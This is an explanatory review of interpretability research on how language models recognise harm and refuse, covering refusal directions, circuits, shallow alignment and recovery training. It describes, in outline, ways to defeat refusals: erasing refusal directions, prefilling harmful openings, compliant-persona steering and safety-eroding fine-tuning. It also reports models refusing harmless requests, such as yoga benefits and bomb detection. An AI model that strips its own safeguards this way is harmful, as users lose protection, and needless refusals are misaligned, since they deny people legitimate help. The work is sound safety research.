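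To trace refusals, the researchers replaced parts of Haiku with a more interpretable substitute they had trained, which has 30 million features, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the first word of the reply. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so working back from that word shows what led to the refusal. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features that mark a user-assistant conversation, the features for dangerous weapons requests activate general harmful-request features, and the model refuses.

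The general features respond to many kinds of harmful request. Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections leading into them and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software, which are mostly active in ordinary text rather than in conversations with an assistant. They also traced the model's replies to 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen strongly connected features that consistently contributed to refusals. Very few of the features they extracted using pretraining text alone concerned refusal. They suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that post-training then connects these to the general features, which trigger a refusal.

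If so, the rarity of harmful requests matters less than the pessimistic argument implies. A feature for toxic gases helps the model predict text about chemistry, industrial accidents and war, so it lowers the expected loss even if nobody asks the model a dangerous question.

Lindsey and colleagues tested part of the chain by switching on a feature for making a bomb at a point in a conversation where such features were inactive. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. When they tried features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, the probability of refusal was at most 6% at every strength they tried. In this case the refusal depended on what the user wanted to do with a bomb, not just on the word.

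This test used a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. Their account of what each training phase contributes is a hypothesis, since they traced only the finished model.

### Refusals before safety training

Some base models, which have only been pretrained, already refuse many harmful requests, so refusal doesn't come entirely from post-training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared three base models with their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless instructions.

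The researchers then tested whether the two versions share an internal mechanism for refusing, by taking the direction that controls refusals in the chat version and erasing or adding it in the base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, erasing the direction removed almost all of the base model's refusals, and adding it raised the refusal rate on harmful instructions above 88%. In these two models, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

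But both models appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals. Developers also filter pretraining data and sometimes add synthetic conversations, which makes "base model" a loose term. To avoid this problem, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful instructions, but bluntly and briefly, and erasing the refusal direction didn't stop it. Post-training may have given this model additional or different mechanisms. In a follow-up check reported below the post, Pythia 12B refused only 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. So a text predictor can learn from ordinary text that assistants decline some requests, but how reliably it does so varies widely.

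### Harmful but accepted, harmless but refused

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by looking at cases where models mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

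Researchers read the activations at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal also differ. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

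Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answered "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

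The first half of this result is stronger than the second. "Certainly" sounds like agreement, so a push toward refusing could hardly have produced it. But "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction could have encouraged it even if the model's judgment had changed. In the matching example about a bomb, pushing along the refusal direction also produced "No", which was the wrong answer there. When a reader of their post raised a related objection, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to encode the output of refusal words, and may not represent a high-level concept of declining to answer. That makes the second stage look shallower than the first.

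Recognition of harm also seems more durable than refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal representation of harmfulness. They used this representation to build a detector that performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

A classifier can appear to detect harm when it has only learned which words harmful prompts contain. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace, examined 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during training. Directions for seven kinds of harm separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of about 0.9 even in a nearly untrained model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, though scores on the reworded prompts rose over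 the rest of training. A high score on familiar wording is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes harm, and the interventions on the cake and bomb prompts are more convincing.

The same study offers modest evidence that the representation of harm forms early in pretraining and becomes strongly connected to behavior in post-training. The relationships between kinds of harm were largely settled early in pretraining. Yet when Maruyama and Pace used the directions to change refusals in the finished model, those taken from post-training worked much better than those from pretraining.

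### One direction, eleven kinds of refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the best-known account of how models respond to harmful requests, examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a direction in its activations. Erasing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing, with little effect on its other abilities, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

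The result suggested that post-training gives a model a dedicated mechanism for refusals, which works like a simple switch. But the researchers looked only at harmful requests, and models also decline requests for other reasons.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Some concerned hate speech, crime or other harms, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model had no means of fulfilling, or that treated it as a human being. Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to zero. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were much closer, at 0.92. Refusals of harmful requests therefore resemble each other but differ considerably from other refusals.

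Yet the eleven directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. When any one of them was added at high strength, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 98% of harmful prompts and at least 88% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from requests that treated the model as human led it to stress that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

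To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma's activations into 16,384 features at each of three layers. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused from accepted prompts. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists, whereas random lists would have shared almost none. Many other features appeared in only one or a few lists, and some of these were tied to a particular style, such as repeated legal disclaimers. Pushing along any of the directions activates many of the shared features, so such experiments make refusal look simpler than it is.

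*C-ΔΘ* (2026) found similar sharing inside Llama 3.1 8B. For each of five kinds of harm, it selected the 20% of channels in the model's feed-forward layers that contributed most to refusals. On average, two kinds of harm shared about 73% of their selected channels (an intersection-over-union of 0.571), compared with 20% for random selections. Refusals of different harms seem to use much of the same machinery.

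It is less clear how far the sharing extends beyond harmful requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two groups of features in Gemma 2 9B, one producing refusals on safety grounds and the other producing deflections in which the model talks about itself. Ablating each group mainly affected its own kind of reply, most clearly at layer 20. The paper presents this as evidence for two circuits rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. This doesn't necessarily contradict the shared core that Joad and colleagues found, since they identified it from which features were active, not by ablating each one. Ablating the safety group at a late layer also changed the form of some replies, from "I cannot provide instructions" to a warning that the request was dangerous. That fits the finding that late features influence how a model refuses as well as whether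 it does.

### A compact circuit with a small trigger

If refusal has a shared mechanism, it should occupy a limited part of the network. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) searched three models for the fewest consecutive layers where intervening on refusal had the same effect as intervening in every layer. Five to seven layers, 11% to 16% of each model, were enough. The ability to write harmful text was spread over a much larger part of the network.

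Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, scored each of about 261,000 connections in Qwen2.5-7B by its contribution to the refusal direction halfway through the network. Silencing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, about 1% of the total, reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. Silencing random sets of the same size barely changed the model's tendency to refuse.

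They then left the 3,000 connections silenced and restored only one number for each token of the prompt, the position of the activations along the refusal direction. The model's tendency to refuse, measured at the end of the prompt, recovered by 94%. So in this model, the circuit works through the direction that researchers had found by averaging. With the same method, a connected set of 699 connections could reconstruct the refusal signal, but the corresponding set for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, needed 16,451. The two tests disrupted the model in different ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but refusal appears to be the more concentrated behavior.

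Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that the connections that transmit an artificial intervention aren't necessarily the ones the model uses by itself, so experiments that only add a direction call for caution. Such experiments show that the direction can cause refusals, but they don't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the point where a model's recognition of a sensitive prompt turns into refusal. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that the prompt is sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, reads this signal and writes a new one. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, boost the new signal without processing the prompt's content again. Frank found candidate gates in nine models from six companies and fully traced the gate and its amplifiers in three of them.

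Much of the evidence comes from political censorship, where prompts can be closely matched in pairs. One pair consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. Frank ran the model on both prompts and swapped the activation of one head at a time between them. Of the ten heads tested, the gate had the largest combined effect, and random relabeling of the prompts almost never produced an effect as large. Silencing the gate also weakened five of the six amplifiers, by 5% to 26%.

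The gate and its amplifiers directly contribute less than 1% of the final refusal signal. Most of it comes from many other attention heads, and about 23% comes from the feed-forward layers. Frank compares the gate to a thermostat, which controls the heating without producing any heat. The comparison slightly overstates the gate's control, because replacing its activation reduced the signal by only 1.1%. The experiments show that the gate helps trigger refusals, but not that refusals depend on it alone. Frank also describes the circuit as partly redundant.

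Refusal is less concentrated in larger models. The table compares the strongest effect of silencing a single head, and the effect of swapping the gate's activation, in three pairs of models.

| Models | Silencing one head | Swapping the gate's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, from 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | 17 times weaker | 3.4% to 2.6% |
| Gemma 2, from 2 to 9 billion | 8 times weaker | 8.4% to 1.9% |
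| Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion | 1.3 times weaker | 1.1% to 3.2% |

A researcher who silenced heads one at a time might therefore find a clear refusal mechanism in a small model and almost nothing in a large one, even though both refuse. Swapping activations still identified a gate in the larger models. But the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so it remains unclear how concentrated refusals are in the biggest commercial systems.

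### Dormant features and personas

Redundancy can make ablation misleading. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for the features that refusals depend on, and found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Ablating only a dormant feature would change nothing, so the feature would look irrelevant to refusal.

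Backup mechanisms could explain why refusals in Llama 3.1 8B partly survived when Joad and colleagues erased a refusal direction. The model normally refused half of the harmful prompts in their test set, and after the erasure it still refused between 35% and 64%, depending on which of eleven directions they had removed. Gemma 2 9B refused at most 15% after they removed a direction derived from harmful requests. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. If so, the single refusal direction reported in 2024 describes some models well but others incompletely.

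Refusal also depends on the character the model is playing. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening an internal direction for a compliant persona lowers the refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers partly restores refusals, but adding it in early layers does not. Erasing the persona direction in late layers restores the normal refusal rate. The persona therefore seems to block the network from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Lu and colleagues' assistant axis, which affects both helpful and harmless behavior, also supports a link between persona and refusal. Even a compact refusal circuit relies on the general structure that determines the model's persona.

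### The same harm in another language

A model that treats a harmful request differently in two languages may have failed to recognize the harm in one of them, or recognized it and failed to act on it. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, investigated which happens in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major languages of India. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts, called experts.

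The middle of the network represents harm in almost the same way in all six languages. The harm directions of the five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English one. The language itself is harder to identify there. A classifier identified it from the activations with 99.6% accuracy in an early layer, 40% in the middle (guessing would give 17%), and 96% near the output.

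The model produces the refusal itself in late layers, through a change in the activations that is almost at right angles to the harm direction. The experts involved also become more specific to each language. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. The shared signal therefore reaches the output through increasingly separate routes, and the route for one language can fail while the others work. The experts also diverge in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

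Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap isn't a failure to detect harm. That is mostly right, but the signal is also weaker outside English. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a size of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages. Suppose a refusal begins once the signal passes 30. The model would then refuse in English and comply in Hindi, although a researcher could detect the harm signal in both. An intervention supports this explanation. When the harm direction was added at every step of an answer, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced a refusal rate of about 13%. Detecting harm is therefore linked to refusing in these languages too, but part of the problem is that the signal is too weak to trigger the refusal.

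Recognition of harm, like refusal, weakens in languages with very little training text, because it depends on general structure learned in pretraining. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared 18 languages in three models and found that harm usually remained detectable in the activations even where refusals had become unreliable, but not in the least-resourced languages.

### One word, spelled out

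The mechanism that triggers refusal can also respond to harmless requests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked "How do I detect a bomb?" The model sensibly advised the user not to touch anything suspicious, to leave the area and to call the police. When the question was written as "How do I detect a B O M B?", the model refused, saying that it didn't give advice about creating explosives.

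The second question is as harmless as the first, and someone who asks it may need the answer urgently. The refusal also doesn't fit the chain that Lindsey and colleagues traced, in which features for making a bomb led to harmful-request features. In a related prompt with the same spelling, Anthropic found no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. Instead, the word "bomb" led almost directly to the harmful-request features, even though the same word in normal spelling didn't cause a refusal.

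Anthropic's researchers guess that the spelled-out word resembles training prompts that tried to get around the model's safeguards, which the model learned to refuse. They have no direct evidence for this. They found no feature for obscured text that feeds the harmful-request features, which would have been one sign of it. Much of the input to the harmful-request features came from activity that their method couldn't explain. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

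The refusal mentioned creating a bomb, which the user hadn't asked about. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features on a longer version of the harmless question, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead. So the model seems to have started refusing first and then named a plausible thing to refuse. If the guess about training examples is right, this refusal mechanism is a patch that misfires on a safety question the model can otherwise answer well.

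### General recognition, narrower binding

The binding between recognizing harm and refusing is narrower than recognition in that it works reliably for fewer inputs. "Narrower" can't refer to the number of directions or features, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary from one kind of harm to another, whereas refusal directions are more alike. Many specific representations of harm therefore lead to a fairly uniform response.

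Frank's censorship data show that a model can recognize a whole category of sensitive topics but refuse only part of it. Classifiers trained on all but one category of political topic recognized the missing category with 91% to 100% accuracy, so the models represent political sensitivity in general. Of fifteen political topics, Qwen3-8B consistently refused only questions about Tiananmen Square. It refused one of eight questions about Falun Gong and none about the other thirteen topics, though some of those answers were slanted or evasive. Its developers may have wanted different responses to different topics, so this isn't necessarily a failure of training.

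Frank suggests that the difference arises because pretraining covers a great many ways to express the same thing and so produces broad understanding, while post-training uses far fewer examples and produces a link that depends more on their form. Frank inferred this from finished models and did not compare versions from before and after post-training. Maruyama and Pace's comparison fits this explanation, but the refusals of base models show that some of this link already exists before post-training.

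If this account is right, the pessimistic argument is wrong about where the weakness lies. Networks devote plenty of structure to representing dangerous things, because text mentions them often, and most of that structure is general. The link from this structure to the right action is the part most likely to be missing or badly formed. Developers can train this link directly, and *HARC* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions improves safety without reducing its general abilities.

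The sleepless driver needs a warning rather than a refusal, so even a perfect link between harmful requests and refusals would not help. The model probably has features for exhaustion and car crashes, but training on refusals does little to connect them to a warning.

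## Refusals that reach only the first words of an answer

Whether a model refuses when it recognizes harm can depend on how far into its answer it is, as well as on the subject. A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, so it could in principle start refusing whenever the answer turns harmful. But in the models that Qi and colleagues examined, safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

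"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" calls safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's behavior mostly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model could also stop and refuse after starting a harmful answer.

### What safety training changed

On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that all the Llama model's refusals of 50 harmful requests began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

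These openings alone make even base models much less likely to comply with harmful instructions. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions in the benchmark. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that someone who begins to refuse usually goes on refusing, so safety training only had to teach them to start with a refusal.

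To find out whether it had done more than that, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero if the two versions make the same prediction. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

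The chat model's behavior fits this pattern. It almost never complied with the harmful instructions when it wrote the whole answer itself. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and the rate rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens. This weakness helps explain why many attacks on chat models succeed.

A model can therefore look very safe without having learned to stop a harmful answer once it has started. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer to 70% of requests and finishes 95% of the answers it starts, so 66.5% of requests get a complete harmful answer. If training lowers the first number to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.095%, and the model looks almost perfect on a test that only counts harmful answers.

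Further training on harmless data can also undo a refusal that depends on a few tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that discouraged changes to the first five tokens of an answer strongly and changes to later tokens only weakly. This time the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Most of the safety lost in the first fine-tuning must therefore have depended on those five positions.

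### Situations that the model stops visiting

Supervised fine-tuning is unlikely to teach recovery, because people seldom write examples of it. Reinforcement learning might seem likely to fill this gap, since the model writes its own practice answers and some of them will start badly. It mostly doesn't, for a reason that Qi and colleagues describe briefly:

1. The model answers a harmful request, and a grader scores the whole answer.
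2. Refusals score well and harmful answers score badly, so training makes refusal openings more likely.
3. As these openings become more common, fewer practice answers start harmfully.
4. The model gets less and less practice at continuing from a harmful start.
5. Once it nearly always refuses immediately, its score is almost perfect, and training has little left to correct.

As harmful openings become rarer, a model quickly loses practice at recovering from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a million answers to harmful requests and recovers by chance from 2% of its harmful openings. If 30% of the answers start harmfully, training can reward 6,000 recoveries. If 0.1% do, it can reward 20. If only one in 100,000 does, the expected number of recoveries is 0.2, so there will probably be none to reward.

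In the expected-loss calculation, the data fixed how often a situation occurred, but here the model's own behavior determines it. Once the model learns to refuse early, partly written harmful answers become rare. Adding more harmful requests does little to make them more common, because the model refuses those immediately too.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the openings are so alike because people tend to refuse in stock phrases and a grader rewards the same phrase whatever the request, so the model doesn't need to learn a different refusal for each kind of harm. They also point to the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its earlier version, which favors changing as few tokens as possible. This explains why the rest of a refusal stays close to what the base model would have written. It explains the lack of recovery less well, at least in reinforcement learning. There the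 penalty is averaged over the answers that the model actually writes, so changing its behavior in situations it never reaches would add almost nothing to the penalty. The model doesn't learn to recover because training doesn't reward that change either.

Two newer methods give models the missing practice in recovering from a bad start. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It starts some practice runs from flawed reasoning that another model wrote. This reasoning is unsafe when the request is harmful and overcautious when it is harmless, so the model learns to recover from both kinds of mistake. *Self-ReSET* (2026) collects flawed starts from the model's own practice runs. A separate safety model checks the reasoning as it unfolds, and the method stores the unsafe beginnings for later training.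 These beginnings reflect the model's current mistakes, whereas another model's reasoning can include mistakes it no longer makes.

### Why later tokens change so little

A lack of training on partly written harmful answers can't fully explain why refusals affect only the first words of an answer. Preference tuning often uses ready-made pairs of answers in which the worse one is a complete harmful answer. In those cases, training includes the later parts of harmful answers as well as their openings, and it pushes down the probability of every token.

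Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why the later tokens might still change little. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. In the idealized version, the base model gives each token of the answer after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$, whether the answer is a refusal or a harmful response.

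In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns little from tokens it already predicts with high probability. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the gradient there is 0.98, compared with 0.01 for "request" after "I cannot fulfill your" if the model gives that word a probability of 0.99.

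The first proposition of Lyu and colleagues makes this general. If $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's scores for possible next tokens, then the effect of the weights on the predicted probabilities after position $t_c$ is less than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The second proposition applies this to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. In both, the early tokens dominate the gradient. A theorem then extends the result to many training steps. If the steps are small enough, the predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's throughout training.

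The measurements support a weaker version of this argument. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But it didn't approach 1, and Lyu and colleagues argue that about 0.5 is already high for open-ended text. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound becomes $C$, which is too loose to rule anything out, and the training signal on a token with a probability of 0.5 is still half its maximum. So later tokens probably supply a weaker signal, but the proof doesn't show that this signal is negligible in real models.

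Consistency also matters outside refusals. If a model starts its reply to the sleepless driver with congratulations, the most natural continuation is more encouragement. A later warning would break with that tone, even if the model had detected the danger by then.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that safety training starts to change the later part of an answer but doesn't finish. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights used at those positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss. A late token affects few terms besides its own, and its signal passes through a longer chain of dependencies. On this account, the model still has something to learn at later positions, but the training signal there is too weak.

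Bach and colleagues treat base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. They found more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, about 45 against 30 early in the answer and 35 against 25 later. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. This is weak evidence because probabilities add up to 1, so the base model must favor some tokens wherever the two models differ, and a high count could equally mean that training had changed a lot. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

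An intervention by Bach and colleagues provides better support. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answers, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the Instruct model did, in proportion to the gap between the two models. In effect, this exaggerated whatever safety training had changed. When the model was given the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the intervention cut its rate of harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2% and barely changed its results on general tests. If training had left the later predictions untouched, there would have been nothing to exaggerate. Training seems to have left a tendency to refuse at these later positions, but it is usually too weak to change the answer.

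The two explanations are compatible, since a token can have a weak training signal both because the model already predicts it and because few later terms depend on it. But they suggest different remedies. Bach and colleagues add training signal at the later positions, while the remedy under the consistency account is to train on examples in which the usual continuation is wrong. For example, a refusal is unexpected after a harmful opening, so the model gives it a low probability $p$ and the training signal is strong.

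### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues had already tried such examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal. Half the time, the refusal came at the start. Otherwise, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which often broke off mid-sentence. To keep the model helpful, they also included ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

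With five supplied tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a test of general helpfulness, judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Training can therefore make refusals less shallow, and it took about as many examples as planting a trigger. But as with some planted triggers, the new behavior did not generalize far beyond its training examples.

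Lyu and colleagues showed this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in an answer that began as a refusal, then having the model continue. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each trained further in a different way. The table gives the rate of harmful continuations after 50 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
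|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on harmful starts helped in both tests, but much less when the harmful text came later. For the third version, the researchers tried 32 insertion points in each example and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. This version did well when the harmful text was inside a refusal and nearly as well when it was at the start. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model should learn to break off a harmful passage wherever it occurs, and that depth alone is the wrong goal.

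Models are also less likely to recover after longer harmful beginnings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models trained by Qi and colleagues' method. After 500 harmful tokens, five times the maximum in the original training recipe, the models refused only about 40% of the time. Further training on harmless instructions reduced refusals even more. In Gemma 2 9B, 50 steps lowered the refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Harmless training data almost never include recovery from a harmful start, so training on them does not maintain the skill.

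### Recognition lasts longer than refusal

A model may still recognize that its answer is harmful even when it fails to stop. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the marker that opens every assistant turn in a chat. They inserted the marker again in the middle of an answer and trained a simple linear classifier on the activations at that point. It distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy, much better than a classifier that read the last word the model had written. On other benchmarks, the classifier at the marker still caught nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens.

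Inserting the marker can also change what the model does. In one version of the method, the model periodically gets the marker again and writes up to 20 tokens, as if starting a new answer. If these contain a refusal, the original answer stops. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B almost never refused, but with the marker it refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The model could still refuse, but did so mainly where an answer normally begins.

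Zhang and colleagues think that training on immediate refusals concentrates safety at the marker because it comes just before every refusal in the data. This fits the finding that activations at the end of the formatted prompt reflect whether a model will refuse. If they are right, the link between recognition and refusal depends on a position in the chat format. In that respect it is a patch, even though the recognition itself is general.

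Fifty steps of harmless fine-tuning were enough to ruin the trained recovery, but after 1,000 steps the classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens. However, a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the classifier worked almost perfectly, but inserting the marker was less effective at producing refusals.

### Making the decision before the answer

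If the first tokens determine the rest of an answer, developers could use them for something better than a stock phrase. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model begins each reply with two short lines. In the first, it assesses what the user wants and whether helping could cause real harm. In the second, it states its decision, "comply" or "refuse", and then it gives its answer.

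They trained the model by reinforcement learning on conversations of several turns. Half were harmless, and in the rest the harmful aim became clear only gradually. Because they built each conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, a simple rule could check the model's decision. The model earned a reward of 1 if its last decision was correct and an actual answer followed, and 0 otherwise. Across five sets of harmful conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B.

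Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. The differences extended over the whole assessment, peaked near the decision and faded in the answer. So training had changed how the model judged the request as well as its opening words. The decision line mattered more for safety than the assessment did. Without it, safety fell on every test, and fell below the original model's on conversations written by human testers. Without the assessment, safety fell less, but the model refused more harmless requests.

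Overwriting the decision with "refuse" made even the untrained models give only safe replies. A refusal phrase had a similar but weaker effect on base models. Overwriting the decision with "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, while the trained ones mostly stayed safe. Training had therefore affected the answer as well as the decision, although the reward checked only that an answer existed.

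This gives recognition more chance to affect the outcome, but the refusals are still mostly shallow. A few tokens of harmful text placed after a decision to refuse removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its protection more gradually, but the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. The two labels also fit poorly with requests such as the sleepless driver's, where the right reply neither refuses nor simply complies. Another version of the method adds a third option, to redirect the user safely, but it needs a separate model to judge the answers.

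The method also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words or otherwise resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate on these prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Half the training conversations were harmless, but that was evidently not enough to prevent the increase.

### Three training methods on three models

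Ma and colleagues started from finished chat models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead took the base versions of three models and trained each by three methods to see how the method shapes refusal from the beginning. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second used the same prompts but added written reasoning about whether a request was harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference tuning.

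The table's first two result columns show how often a model gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful prompts, most of which disguise the request. The last column shows how often it refused the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
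| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
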